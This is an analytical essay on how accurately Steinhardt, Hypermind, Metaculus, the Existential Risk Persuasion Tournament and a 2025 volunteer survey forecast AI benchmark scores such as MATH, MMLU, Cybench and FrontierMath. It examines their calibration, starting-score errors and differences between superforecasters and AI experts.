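Steinhardt called his reasoning "good but not great" and thought many of the factors had turned out to be about as large as he expected. That seems a little generous. If his guesses about the actual gains are right, his middle estimates were wrong by a combined 23 points across the six rows. The errors went in both directions and mostly cancelled, so the totals differed by only 5 points.

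OpenAI did build the improvement in the first row, a better way of choosing among answers. It used a second model that judged every step of each solution, which raised the score to 78.2%. That was almost 9 points above the official record, close to the 8-point gain that Steinhardt had found easy to imagine. But the researchers had trained the second model partly on MATH test problems, so the score didn't count toward the result he was forecasting.

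### Gains that were not on the list

An itemised forecast leaves out any improvement that the forecaster hasn't thought of. Steinhardt's main omission was the gain from training on additional general text. He estimated the benefit of a larger model while holding the amount of text constant, but developers usually train larger models on more text.

Omissions like this one lower a forecast based on a list of possible gains. But Steinhardt also forgot that a new model could lose some of the old one's advantages, which raised his forecast. His list treated Minerva as a base that somebody would improve, but the next record came from another company's model, which had much less specialised training than Minerva.

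He drew two further lessons from the exercise. Companies may raise scores with methods they don't report, which makes a list of known methods too pessimistic. The list may also be too optimistic, because some well-known methods may go untried on a particular benchmark simply because nobody has got round to it.

An obvious remedy is to add a line for "other" sources, and Steinhardt concluded that he should think more about them. One post-mortem isn't enough to determine how large that line should be. By his figures, the forgotten training text added 2 points and the reduction in specialised training subtracted 1, so the correct entry for "other" would have been only about 1 point. The allowance would have mattered far more in 2021, when forecasters did not foresee Minerva.

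It's also unclear whether the list improved the forecast. Simply assuming 60% of the previous pace produced the same median, and the record rose at about 55% of the pace Steinhardt had extrapolated. The list's main advantage was giving him specific claims to check a year later, so he could learn more about why a forecast succeeded than he could have from a trend line.

### The MMLU forecast

For MMLU, Steinhardt relied more on the trend, because more teams had already tried the test and he saw fewer obvious ways to improve scores. Among models that saw only a few sample questions before the test, the record had risen by 0.8 to 2.5 points a month, depending on the starting date. He chose 1.2 points a month and assumed that progress would continue at 75% of that pace, which meant 10.8 points over the year.

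The starting point mattered more. Chinchilla held the record at 67.5%, but Minerva was much better at the science and mathematics subjects, which make up 19 of MMLU's 57. A model as good as Chinchilla in the other subjects and as good as Minerva in these would score:

67.5 + (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 74.2%

Steinhardt used 74.2% as his starting point, although no system had reached that score and he gave only a 65% chance that somebody would combine the two models' strengths. Adding 10.8 points gave 85%, while adding 5 points for a few further improvements gave 79.2%. He leaned towards 83%, but subtracted a point to allow for an 18% chance that no record-setting language model would appear.

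GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU after seeing five sample questions with their answers. OpenAI hadn't trained it specifically for MMLU, and it answered without writing out its reasoning or looking anything up. Steinhardt had correctly expected general improvements in language models to matter more than work aimed at MMLU, but he thought he had slightly underestimated the benefit of scaling up.

He wrongly assumed that progress would slow. The record rose by 18.9 points, while at the old pace it would have risen by 14.4. If he had applied his slower trend to the real record of 67.5%, he would have predicted 78.3%, eight points below the result. He started instead from a hypothetical score of 74.2%, which offset most of the error.

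### One model set both records

Steinhardt noted that two results were too few to prove he was a good forecaster. Even if a forecaster were so overconfident that their bell curves were half as wide as they should be, two independent results would both fall inside the 90% intervals about a third of the time. Percentiles of 41 and 66 are good results, but a poorly calibrated forecaster could easily get them by luck. The two results also weren't independent, because both relied on GPT-4.

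The ranking of the MMLU forecasters depended on when GPT-4 was released. At the end of February 2023, with four months left, the record was still Flan-PaLM's 75.2%, less than 3 points above Hypermind's median and at about Steinhardt's 21st percentile. Hypermind then looked like the best of the three forecasters. GPT-4 reversed the order in a day, much as Minerva had changed the MATH result in 2022. Steinhardt's distribution was wide enough to include both scores and Hypermind's wasn't, which is a better reason to prefer his forecast than the distance between his median and the result.

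### Forecasts that nobody updated

The former participant who recalled Hypermind's display of current scores also asked whether the 2023 results included forecasts from 2021. If some people had never revised their forecasts, the crowd's median would have partly reflected outdated views.

Old forecasts could explain some of the MMLU miss, but the share of them needed to produce Hypermind's figures differs widely between the two questions. If everyone who updated agreed with Metaculus, and Hypermind's figure was a simple average of old and new forecasts, about 54% of the MMLU forecasts would have to be old to give an average of 72.5%. For MATH the share is only 19%, because even a few old forecasts near 21% would have lowered the average a lot. Participants could have updated one forecast and not the other, but it's more likely that many of those who updated their MMLU forecasts still set them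 too low.

Metaculus had the opposite problem, because its forecasters could keep updating as news arrived. In its question *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset*, the crowd forecast shown beside the result has a median of 86.6%, with the middle half between 85.6% and 87.9%. A range that narrow almost certainly dates from after GPT-4's release. The forecast still puts a quarter of the probability below 85.6%, although GPT-4 had already scored higher, so some participants had probably not updated here either.

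The equivalent Metaculus forecast for MATH was less accurate. Its median was 76.3% and its middle half ran from 70.7% to 79.5%, so the result of 69.6% fell below that range. Since July 2022, the crowd had moved further from the outcome and become more confident. Some forecasters may have expected OpenAI's 78.2% to count, although it was ineligible.

Comparing the forecasts by Metaculus's own scores is also unfair. The crowd scored 49.4 points for MMLU and 7.1 for MATH, on a scale where a forecast that treats every outcome as equally likely scores 0. Metaculus averages points over the life of a question, and the answer to the MMLU question was effectively public for more than three months of the year it was open. The forecasts from July 2022 are a much better measure of foresight.

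### Forecasters who knew about GPT-4

The same participant, who had taken part in both Hypermind's contest and the XPT, also said they had skipped the MMLU question, among others, after learning GPT-4's result "many months before the public". The commenter didn't give a date, but at least one person in the pool knew the score that would settle the question while others were forecasting it.

Another reader objected that prediction markets should welcome insiders, because their information makes the forecasts more accurate. The participant strongly disagreed, arguing that OpenAI's employees and outside testers had promised to keep its secrets, and that using them to forecast would break that promise even if it helped the market.

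They were partly arguing about different things. Forecasts from people who have seen the model are useful for getting the best estimate of next year's MMLU score, but they should be excluded when testing whether outsiders can forecast AI progress. Steinhardt's comparison was an attempt at such a test, so the participant's decision to stay out made it better evidence, even though that decision may have made Hypermind's forecast less accurate.

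There is no sign that insiders distorted any of the three forecasts, though nobody checked. A single insider would barely have shifted the median forecast of the 36 people who predicted the MMLU score on Metaculus, and Hypermind's forecast was too far below GPT-4's score for secret knowledge to have influenced it much. But forecasting sites can't easily tell a well-informed guess from a leaked result, and the people most likely to have early access to a new model are also the ones organisers want to recruit as AI experts.

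## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), superforecasters and AI experts answered the same benchmark questions at the same time, which had not happened in any of the earlier contests. The tournament overlapped with the second round of forecasts on Hypermind and Metaculus, but its questions were about scores in 2024 instead of 2023. Its main subject was the danger of human extinction and other global catastrophes by 2100. The organisers also asked nearer-term questions, including ones about scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY and a gold medal for AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad, to learn whether people who forecast the next few years well hold different views about the rest of the century.

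### Participants, stages and prizes

The organisers' report lists 169 participants, made up of 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI, 15 in long-run risks generally, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons and 9 in climate change. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) instead gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but the report's breakdown of the experts adds up to 80.

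The superforecasters had earned that name in the Good Judgment Project's tournaments, on questions that resolved much sooner than most of those in the XPT. To find experts, the organisers contacted university departments, research laboratories and organisations working on existential risk, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. They then screened hundreds of applicants by their publications and work history. Of the experts they chose, 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many effective altruists regard AI as a major danger. These experts probably expected faster progress than most machine-learning researchers did, so the XPT doesn't show what the average researcher would have predicted.

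The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the organisers then put superforecasters and experts in separate online groups. Later they merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts so the two sides could argue. Everyone then forecast individually again, so no group had to agree on a number. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. The typical first-stage forecast dates from July 2022 and the typical final one from October.

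The organisers offered prizes for accurate forecasts and for written explanations that helped other people forecast better. They could check forecasts for 2024 against the outcomes soon enough to award prizes, but not forecasts for 2100. For the distant questions, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for correctly predicting what other forecasters will say.

Experts dropped out of the tournament at a much higher rate than superforecasters, 51% against 19%. If AI experts dropped out at the same rate as the other experts, only about 16 of the 32 stayed to the end. Not everyone answered every question, either. On two questions about the arrival of advanced AI, Hadshar reports answers from five and nine AI experts, compared with around 30 superforecasters. If similarly few AI experts answered the benchmark questions, one or two people could have noticeably shifted the experts'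 median.

### Minerva and the first stage

In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, so they saw only a 5% chance of a higher score. Minerva reached 50.3% on 30 June 2022, while that stage was still open. A forecaster who knew this and still set the 95th percentile at 55% would have been 95% sure that two more years of research would add less than five points.

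A simpler explanation is that many of the superforecasters hadn't heard of Minerva. Steinhardt thought some might have run out of time, because the result came out close to the first deadline, but he still took the forecast as a sign of poor intuitions about AI. The AI experts' first-stage forecasts were much higher, though he acknowledged that they may just have seen the news sooner. Following the research is an advantage of being an expert, but it doesn't show that experts are good at predicting future results.

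By October the superforecasters had raised their 95th percentile to about 93%. At least one participant had read Steinhardt's account of the Hypermind contest by then, and wrote that they took the gap between the predicted 12.7% and the actual 50.3% "as a warning to not underestimate future progress."

The AI experts' final median forecast for MATH in 2024 was 80%. Steinhardt registered a median forecast of 80.7% for the same year at around the same time. The two forecasts may not have been independent, since some participants were reading his blog, though not necessarily the post with his predictions.

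It is hard to tell how much of the superforecasters' change came from arguing with experts and how much from the news about Minerva. Discussion didn't reliably reduce disagreement on other AI questions. Hadshar reports that during the tournament, the spread of estimates for when advanced AI would arrive shrank by 38% among superforecasters but grew by 35% among AI experts.

Discussion may even have made the experts' forecasts worse on one question, the cost of the most expensive training run. The experts started with much higher estimates than the superforecasters and lowered them after the groups talked, while the superforecasters raised theirs only slightly. Both groups ended up predicting that the most expensive run in 2030 would cost about $100 million to $180 million. In 2023, Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper argued on their blog Planned Obsolescence that this was far too low, and that a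 run would probably pass $1 billion by 2025.

The forecasts of spending for 2024 already looked low when the organisers published them. The superforecasters' median was $35 million and the experts' was $65 million, while GPT-4 cost about $60 million, according to one uncertain estimate. Anyone who expected so little spending would also have had reason to expect slower benchmark progress.

### Steinhardt's check in 2023

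When Steinhardt compared forecasters in August 2023, the XPT's benchmark questions were still at least a year from resolving, so he used the then-current Metaculus forecasts for 2024 in place of the results. The median forecasts were 88.9% for MATH and 90.2% for MMLU. The Metaculus crowd had done well the year before, and it had an extra year of information, including GPT-4's scores.

Every XPT median was below the Metaculus median. A low median isn't a serious error if the forecast is wide enough, so Steinhardt looked at the upper tails. He asked what probability Metaculus forecasters gave to a result above each group's 95th percentile.

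| Forecast for 2024 | 95th percentile for MATH | Chance of a higher MATH score, according to Metaculus | Chance of an MMLU score above the group's 95th percentile, according to Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | about 93% | 25% | 50% |
| XPT AI experts | 95% | 15% | 30% |
| Steinhardt | 97.5% | 7% | – |

The figure of 93% is an estimate. Metaculus gave a 50% chance of a MATH score above 88.9% and a 15% chance of one above 95%, and a straight line between those points gives a 25% chance at about 93%. MMLU needs no such estimate. If Metaculus forecasters, who were better informed by then, gave a 50% chance of a score above the superforecasters' 95th percentile, that percentile must have been close to the Metaculus median of 90.2%.

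The experts' median forecast for MATH was almost the same as Steinhardt's, so they differed mainly in the tail. He attributed his wider range to practice at calibration and said most novices underestimate how wide such a range has to be. Overall, he ranked Metaculus and himself first, then the XPT's AI experts, then its superforecasters, and then Hypermind.

He suggested two possible reasons why the experts had done better than he expected. People who agree to register forecasts may be better than average at forecasting, and writing down a number with a little money at stake probably makes people more careful than they are in conversation.

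The check is somewhat unfair to the 2022 forecasters. Over many questions, outcomes should exceed a good forecaster's 95th percentile one time in twenty, but after a year of surprising news the chance on any particular question can be much higher than 5%. GPT-4 was such news, and it affected both benchmarks. The comparison between superforecasters and experts is more reliable, since neither group had seen that year's news. The experts did better on this test despite their narrower range because their whole forecast was higher.

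### How likely did they think the results were?

With the results in, the Forecasting Research Institute calculated how much probability each group had given to what happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score in 2024 | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score in 2024 | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score in 2024 | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level Olympiad performance by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
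| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each result between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did.

These numbers are easiest to understand as the chance of a result at least as good as the real one. Participants gave percentiles of their forecasts, so calculating that chance requires drawing a curve through the percentiles and measuring how much of the distribution lies above the actual score. The answer also depends on whether one does this for each person and averages the probabilities, or does it once for the group's combined forecast. The institute's summary gives neither the scores it used nor its full method, but the forecasts offer some clues.

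The AI experts' median for MATH was 80% and their 95th percentile was 95%. If their combined forecast gave a 21.4% chance of a score at least as high as the result, the result must have been between about 87% and 90%, depending on the shape of the distribution. The superforecasters' figures also fit a score in that range. But Metaculus resolved its own question about the best MATH score before 1 January 2025 at 94.8%, and the experts' combined forecast gave a score at least that high only a little over a 5% chance.

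So either the XPT question had an earlier deadline or stricter rules, or the institute averaged individual probabilities. Averaging can make a large difference: if one expert gives a result a 40% chance and another gives it 3%, their average is 21.5%. If the XPT question did resolve at 94.8%, and the groups' combined forecasts are the right ones to judge, the experts did considerably worse on MATH than the table suggests.

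The superforecasters gave the MMLU result a 7.2% chance, and their 95th percentile was about 90.2%. On the combined forecast, these figures imply a result a little under 90%, only a few points above GPT-4's score in March 2023.

The Olympiad figures come from a different kind of question, which asked in what year an AI would win a gold medal. Each probability is the share of the forecast that falls before July 2025, when AI systems reached gold level. On a similar question about the date of advanced AI, participants gave their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. If they did the same here, July 2025 came before the earliest date the superforecasters gave, and their 2.3% depends on an assumption about how to spread the probability before that date. The result clearly surprised them, but a different assumption could easily have given 1% or 4%.

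### Was progress badly underestimated?

The AI experts gave the MATH result about a one in five chance and the MMLU result one in four, so "badly underestimated" is too strong a description of their forecasts. The QuALITY result, which they gave a 43.5% chance, was hardly a surprise. Even the Olympiad result was just within their 90% interval. The Hypermind crowd in 2021 had considered Minerva's score almost impossible, a far more serious error.

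The phrase fits the superforecasters better. The MATH and MMLU results were near the edge of the superforecasters' 90% intervals and the Olympiad result was outside, although they too had given the QuALITY score a reasonable probability.

Later summaries sometimes conflate these cases. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) applies Steinhardt's phrase "the far right tail of their predicted distributions" to both AI experts and superforecasters. Steinhardt was describing the Hypermind crowd's forecasts for 2022. His evidence about experts that year was anecdotal and included no forecast distributions. The review adds that machine-learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, which is closer to the XPT's results.

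Each of the experts' misses was modest, but all four were in the same direction. One tempting way to take this into account is to multiply the probabilities:

Superforecasters: 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003, or 0.003%

AI experts: 0.214 × 0.250 × 0.435 × 0.086 ≈ 0.002, or 0.2%

These figures make both groups look worse than they were, even if the four questions were independent. A forecaster whose medians were exactly right every time would have given each result a 50% chance, and the product would be only 6%. For the same reason, the averages in the table should be compared with 50% rather than 100%.

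A fairer question is how often a well-calibrated forecaster would get a product as low as this by bad luck. If the product is x, and L stands for −ln(x), the answer for four independent questions is:

x × (1 + L + L²/2 + L³/6)

For the experts, x is 0.002 and L is about 6.2, which gives 13%. The superforecasters' figure is 0.8%. A similar test on the averages gives 4% for the experts and 0.1% for the superforecasters. The experts' record is therefore suspicious but could be bad luck, while bad luck alone is a poor explanation for the superforecasters' record.

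The questions were not independent, though. Suppose Dora thinks there is a 20% chance of a burst of progress in language models, in which case all four results will happen, and that otherwise none will. She then gives each result a 20% chance. Multiplying the four chances gives 0.16%, but she thinks the chance of all four happening is 20%.

Real forecasts are somewhere between Dora's case and full independence. The chance of all four results can be no higher than the chance of the least likely one, which was 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. It is probably well above the product of the four separate chances, because MATH, MMLU and QuALITY all test language models, and better reasoning helps with both MATH and the Olympiad. The tests for bad luck are too harsh for the same reason.

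The institute also chose to highlight these four results from among the XPT's indicators of AI progress. If it chose them partly because they were surprising, they make the forecasters look less accurate than they were. The difference between the groups is harder to attribute to bad luck, because both answered the same questions and the experts gave each of the four results a higher probability.

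### Why the superforecasters expected less

Peter McCluskey took part as a superforecaster but was more worried about AI than most of the others. He reported that many of them suspected recent progress was more of the hype that had led to disappointment before. He found this understandable, because someone who follows AI through newspaper headlines sees some 75 years of exaggerated promises, and a field rarely switches quickly from overstating its progress to understating it. McCluskey believed that AI had made that switch, but he couldn't get the others to look closely enough to see why he thought so.

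McCluskey's main success was with a participant who found it very mysterious how an AI could understand cause and effect. He pointed them to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of causation, and the participant began to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey guessed that this person had other, similar doubts that never came up.

The teams' written explanations contain similar arguments. Hadshar's summary of them lists impressive recent progress as a reason to expect advanced AI sooner, along with the objection that this gives too much weight to the recent past. For MATH in 2022, the recent past was a much better guide than the long history of disappointments in AI, though the objection is often good advice on geopolitical questions, since most crises fade and most governments survive the year.

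### The other resolved questions

AI benchmarks were only a small part of the tournament. Of its 172 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute scored 38 that had resolved by mid-2025, which also covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons and clean energy. Superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate on these questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and was not statistically significant.

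The experts' advantage on AI therefore didn't carry over to the other subjects, and the climate questions suggest a reason:

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Here too the experts expected faster progress in their own field than the superforecasters did, but this time it made them less accurate. The climate and AI experts were different people, but specialists may tend to expect a lot from the technology they work on. If so, the AI experts did well partly because AI happened to progress quickly, and the same optimism would have made them less accurate in a slow period. Two climate questions aren't enough to establish this, but they are a reason not to assume that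 AI experts will always beat superforecasters on AI.

Individual participants, whether superforecasters or experts, failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy substantially, but there was only weak evidence that the median forecasts beat the no-change rule, and none that they beat the trend rule.

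The no-change rule would have performed very badly on AI benchmarks. Applied to MATH in October 2022, it gives a forecast of 50.3% for 2024. The AI experts' median forecast was 80%, and the record had already reached 69.6% by mid-2023. The rule's good results on other questions are no reason to trust it on a test that laboratories are trying to beat. Similarly, the two groups' equal accuracy over 38 questions doesn't mean that they were equally accurate on the four that concern AI most directly.

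### Accuracy and fear of AI

The AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the superforecasters put it at 0.38%. The experts forecast the benchmark results more accurately, which might be a reason to trust their estimate of the risk more.

The individual forecasts don't support this. The institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various long-term risks, and every correlation was close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants was not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

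However, the accuracy scores cover questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons as well as AI, which weakens that finding. If the people who foresaw rapid progress on MATH did hold different views about AI risk, the questions on other subjects could hide the connection.

The participants who were most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future, but not for the next few years. When people who disagree about 2100 give similar answers about 2024, the results for 2024 can't show which of them is right. Forecasters disagreed more about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%.

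### Complaints about effort

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the XPT as an attempt to reach agreement, which failed in most areas. In the comments, several participants blamed the quality of the discussion. One, who believed the organisers had wrongly counted them as a superforecaster, said that only about a third of their group had joined the discussion. Another had seen people rate an event as more likely by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible, and recalled an estimate that fewer than 100 humans would ever live in the future. A third suspected that the organisers had not been very strict in choosing superforecasters.

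Others had a better experience. One participant replied that most of the best discussions came in the later stages, which some of the critics had not seen. McCluskey thought the early persuasion was moderately productive, but said it went on for nearly three months and had mostly stopped changing minds after a couple of weeks. The organisers asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 of the tournament's 59 questions and encouraged them to look at more, but McCluskey would have preferred to spend the time on a few central disagreements about AI.

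Only a handful of anecdotes suggest that many of the superforecasters didn't deserve the name, which would make their low forecasts weak evidence about superforecasters in general. The tournament's scores suggest the opposite. On the resolved questions, the institute's sample of educated members of the public finished 1.82 standard deviations below the median XPT participant, at about the third percentile. The public sample would not have trailed by so much if the tournament had been full of careless amateurs.

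A few absurd answers also have little effect on a median, because an estimate of 1% counts the same as any other estimate below the middle. Ordinary carelessness is a bigger problem, because it can push many forecasts in the same direction. A forecaster who doesn't look up the latest record will usually start from an older, lower one, as many of the superforecasters seem to have done with MATH in the first stage.

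## Volunteer forecasts of harder benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

By late 2024, MATH and MMLU were close to saturation, and the next large forecasting exercise used harder tests. The website AI Digest ran it with the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. From 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, anyone could forecast the best scores AI systems would reach by 31 December 2025. One of the organisers was Eli Lifland, whose MATH forecast in the 2021 Hypermind contest had been far off.

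Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) note in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that the 421 respondents could skip any question. Few had more than five years' experience in AI. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 90% expected this by 2040. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, like human extinction. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the organisers, suspects that the respondents expected faster near-term progress than almost anyone else in the world.

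### Five benchmarks and their results

The survey asked about five benchmarks:

- RE-Bench consists of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, such as making a piece of code run faster. It comes from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The code supplied at the start scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1, so a system can score above 1.
- SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The system edits the code, and automatic tests check whether the edit works.
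- Cybench consists of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. The fastest human teams needed between 2 minutes and 25 hours for each.
- OSWorld consists of 369 everyday computer tasks, such as updating a spreadsheet from pictures of receipts. Computer science students complete 72.4% of them.
- FrontierMath consists of several hundred original mathematics problems that typically take specialists hours or days, with answers that a program can check.

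| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Result minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 points |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 points |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 points |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 points |

Two of the five medians were almost exactly right, and one was too high. These forecasts were much better than Hypermind's in 2021, but the Cybench miss was still serious. In log-odds, it was about half as large as the miss on MATH in 2022 and slightly larger than Hypermind's miss on MMLU in 2023. The SWE-bench and OSWorld misses were about equal on that scale.

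The RE-Bench result is somewhat uncertain because it comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which METR tested on only five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI notes that two other strong models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, might have scored higher if anyone had tested them, in which case the forecast was too low. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis.

### How o3 changed the starting scores

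About three weeks after the survey opened, OpenAI announced its o3 reasoning model and reported a score of 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous record was 2%. Everyone who answered later already knew about 22 of the 39 points by which the record would rise. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 of the people on the final leaderboard made their forecasts before the announcement and 275 after it.

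Neither group's median was accurate on FrontierMath. Epoch AI puts the early median about 30 points below the result and the late one about 10 points above it, or roughly 11% and 50%. The survey's overall median of 40% lies between the two. If nearly all the early forecasts were below 40%, the overall median was the 25th percentile of the late forecasts. It would have been lower with more early respondents and higher with fewer, so its apparent accuracy in the table depends a lot on when people happened to answer.

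The early group underpredicted FrontierMath almost as badly as the Hypermind crowd underpredicted MATH. Its forecast was too low by about 1.7 in log-odds, compared with 1.9 for Hypermind's 2022 forecast. Each benchmark was new and had a record score below 10% until one company multiplied it with a single announcement. The early respondents in 2024 made this error even though they were enthusiasts who expected rapid progress and could have read about Minerva.

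The leaderboard also shows how much the announcement helped. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project came 41st overall but 8th among the early forecasters, so early forecasters took only 8 of the top 41 places. Their share of all forecasters would have given them about 14.

The late group's forecast may have been too high partly because of the starting score. The 24% came from a test run by OpenAI, while the final result came from Epoch AI's own tests, in which o3's best score was 18.7%. The late group expected a gain of about 26 points. Adding that gain to 18.7% gives about 45%, which is only about 4 points too high.

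SWE-bench Verified had a similar problem. OpenAI reported 71.7% for o3, but Binksmith and colleagues did not count this score because they understood it to be the best of five attempts at each problem. They accepted only single attempts, since programmers fixing real software usually can't check their work against the benchmark's tests. The best eligible score at the end of December was 62%, but some respondents started from 72%. The median forecast of 88% was about 16 points above o3's score. The same gain from 62% would have given 78%, which is closer to the actual 80.9%.

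The starting score for Cybench was too low. The organisers told respondents that the record was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had tested OpenAI's o1 and found that it solved 45%. Respondents expected a gain of 27 points, to 62%. The same gain from 45% would have given 72% and halved the forecast's error.

So on all three benchmarks a wrong or incomparable starting score could explain a good part of the error, which is in the expected direction. This explanation came after the results were known, and respondents didn't all add a fixed gain to the score they were shown. But it fits the former Hypermind participant's suspicion that the displayed score had pulled down the less informed forecasts. Organisers could easily fix the problem by checking the record score more thoroughly and telling everyone when it changes.

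### The reasons respondents gave

A few dozen respondents explained their Cybench forecasts, and Epoch AI finds two weaknesses in their explanations. Many remarked that the tasks were hard without extrapolating the existing trend, and it isn't clear how they arrived at a number. Many also thought that companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test, because the scores would invite scrutiny and suggest that their models could carry out dangerous attacks.

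The second argument was sensible, but it works only if all the leading companies hold back, because one company is enough to set a record. Anthropic didn't hold back, and in her review on Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra traces the result to Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 32 of the 39 Cybench tasks that Anthropic had set up.

Respondents who expected very high scores on SWE-bench Verified had better arguments. They pointed out that reasoning models are well suited to programming, that companies work hard to raise their scores on this particular test, and that benchmarks tend to saturate quickly once scores start to climb. The last argument is the obvious lesson of MATH and MMLU. Epoch AI thinks all three were broadly right and is slightly puzzled that the record stopped at 81%. Taken together, the models it had tested had solved 87% of the problems, so even a perfect combination of them would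 have fallen just short of the median forecast. (Some of the problems are themselves faulty, which makes the benchmark's real ceiling uncertain.)

The AI Futures Project made the same mistake in its scenario *AI 2027*, which started from a score of 72% on SWE-bench Verified and forecast 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, and the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* calls this progress surprisingly slow.

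Optimists about OSWorld saw it as an engineering problem that more time and effort would solve, while pessimists thought the tasks required a model to understand what was on a screen, which language models did badly. Both groups may have been right about the models, but many OSWorld tasks can be done without looking at the screen, and few people seem to have known this at the time.

Some of the forecasts were careless. Several people forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, which is the average of the estimated maximum scores on its seven tasks. Most of those who forecast less than 0.9 gave no real reasons. These forecasts had little effect on the median.

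### How wide were the intervals?

Respondents could add an 80% credible interval to each forecast, and between 127 and 149 people did so for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Share of 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 76.5% |
| Cybench | 70.0% |

The average is 81%, almost exactly what good calibration would give. Even on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low, most forecasters' intervals contained the result.

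The hundreds of intervals were all for the same five results, which is still a very small sample. The people who gave intervals were a minority of respondents, and probably the more careful ones. On the survey's question about the revenue of three AI companies, only 58% of the intervals contained the answer, so this group wasn't well calibrated on every question.

### Short and long timelines

Respondents who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but their forecasts were no more accurate. On the five benchmarks, the first group's mean score was −0.014 and the second group's was +0.059. Individual scores on the leaderboard ranged from about −6 to 2, so this difference was small, and it could easily be chance (p = 0.39).

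Epoch AI points out that people with longer timelines don't necessarily expect slower progress on benchmarks, because someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still think they are weak evidence that AI can replace human workers. Its example is Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AI able to replace human workers is decades away. He and Lifland differ a good deal on timelines, and an important part of their disagreement is over how much benchmarks mean.

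The respondents who gave later dates for human-level AI forecast the benchmarks as well as the others did, which makes it hard to accept an inference that the AI Futures Project draws from the survey. The project notes that respondents were about right on benchmarks and that their median date for human-level AI was 2030, so a naive reading would put the world on track for 2030. The same argument would support the later dates too.

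### Why were the medians so good?

The short horizon is the simplest explanation, but it can't be the full one. Respondents forecast scores only 11 to 13 months ahead, while the XPT's participants forecast them two years ahead. However, Hypermind's crowd forecast only nine months ahead in 2021 and still missed badly on MATH.

A better explanation is that most of the 2025 benchmarks already had a usable trend. The OSWorld record had doubled from 12% to 24.5% between April and late 2024, SWE-bench Verified was already above 50%, and models had solved a third of Cybench. FrontierMath was the exception, with a record of 2%, and the people who forecast it without knowing about o3 did about as badly as the Hypermind crowd had done on MATH. Two cases aren't enough to establish a rule, but they support Owain Evans' advice to be especially uncertain about new benchmarks with very low scores.

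Self-selection probably also made the forecasts more accurate, since progress was fast and few sceptics took the survey. But the respondents underestimated revenue: they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualized $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the figure was $30.4 billion. If general optimism explained the survey's results, it should have helped most on a question like this.

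Predictions that individuals posted publicly did much worse than surveys. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of public predictions, found that most of the predictions about 2025 that it checked overestimated AI. One person forecast a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, but the best score the collection lists is 37.2%. The collection warns that people who make striking predictions in public tend to be those who expect striking progress. Surveys have the same problem, but they also include people who wouldn't have posted a prediction, and their medians aren't affected by how extreme the highest forecasts are.

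It is harder to tell whether forecasters had learned from 2021, because these were mostly different people answering different questions. The clearest sign of learning is that respondents overestimated SWE-bench scores, since some explicitly expected them to rise sharply, as scores had on earlier tests. The late group also overestimated FrontierMath scores. Forecasters who had corrected a bias would ideally err in both directions, although this evidence suggests that on FrontierMath they corrected it only because of o3.

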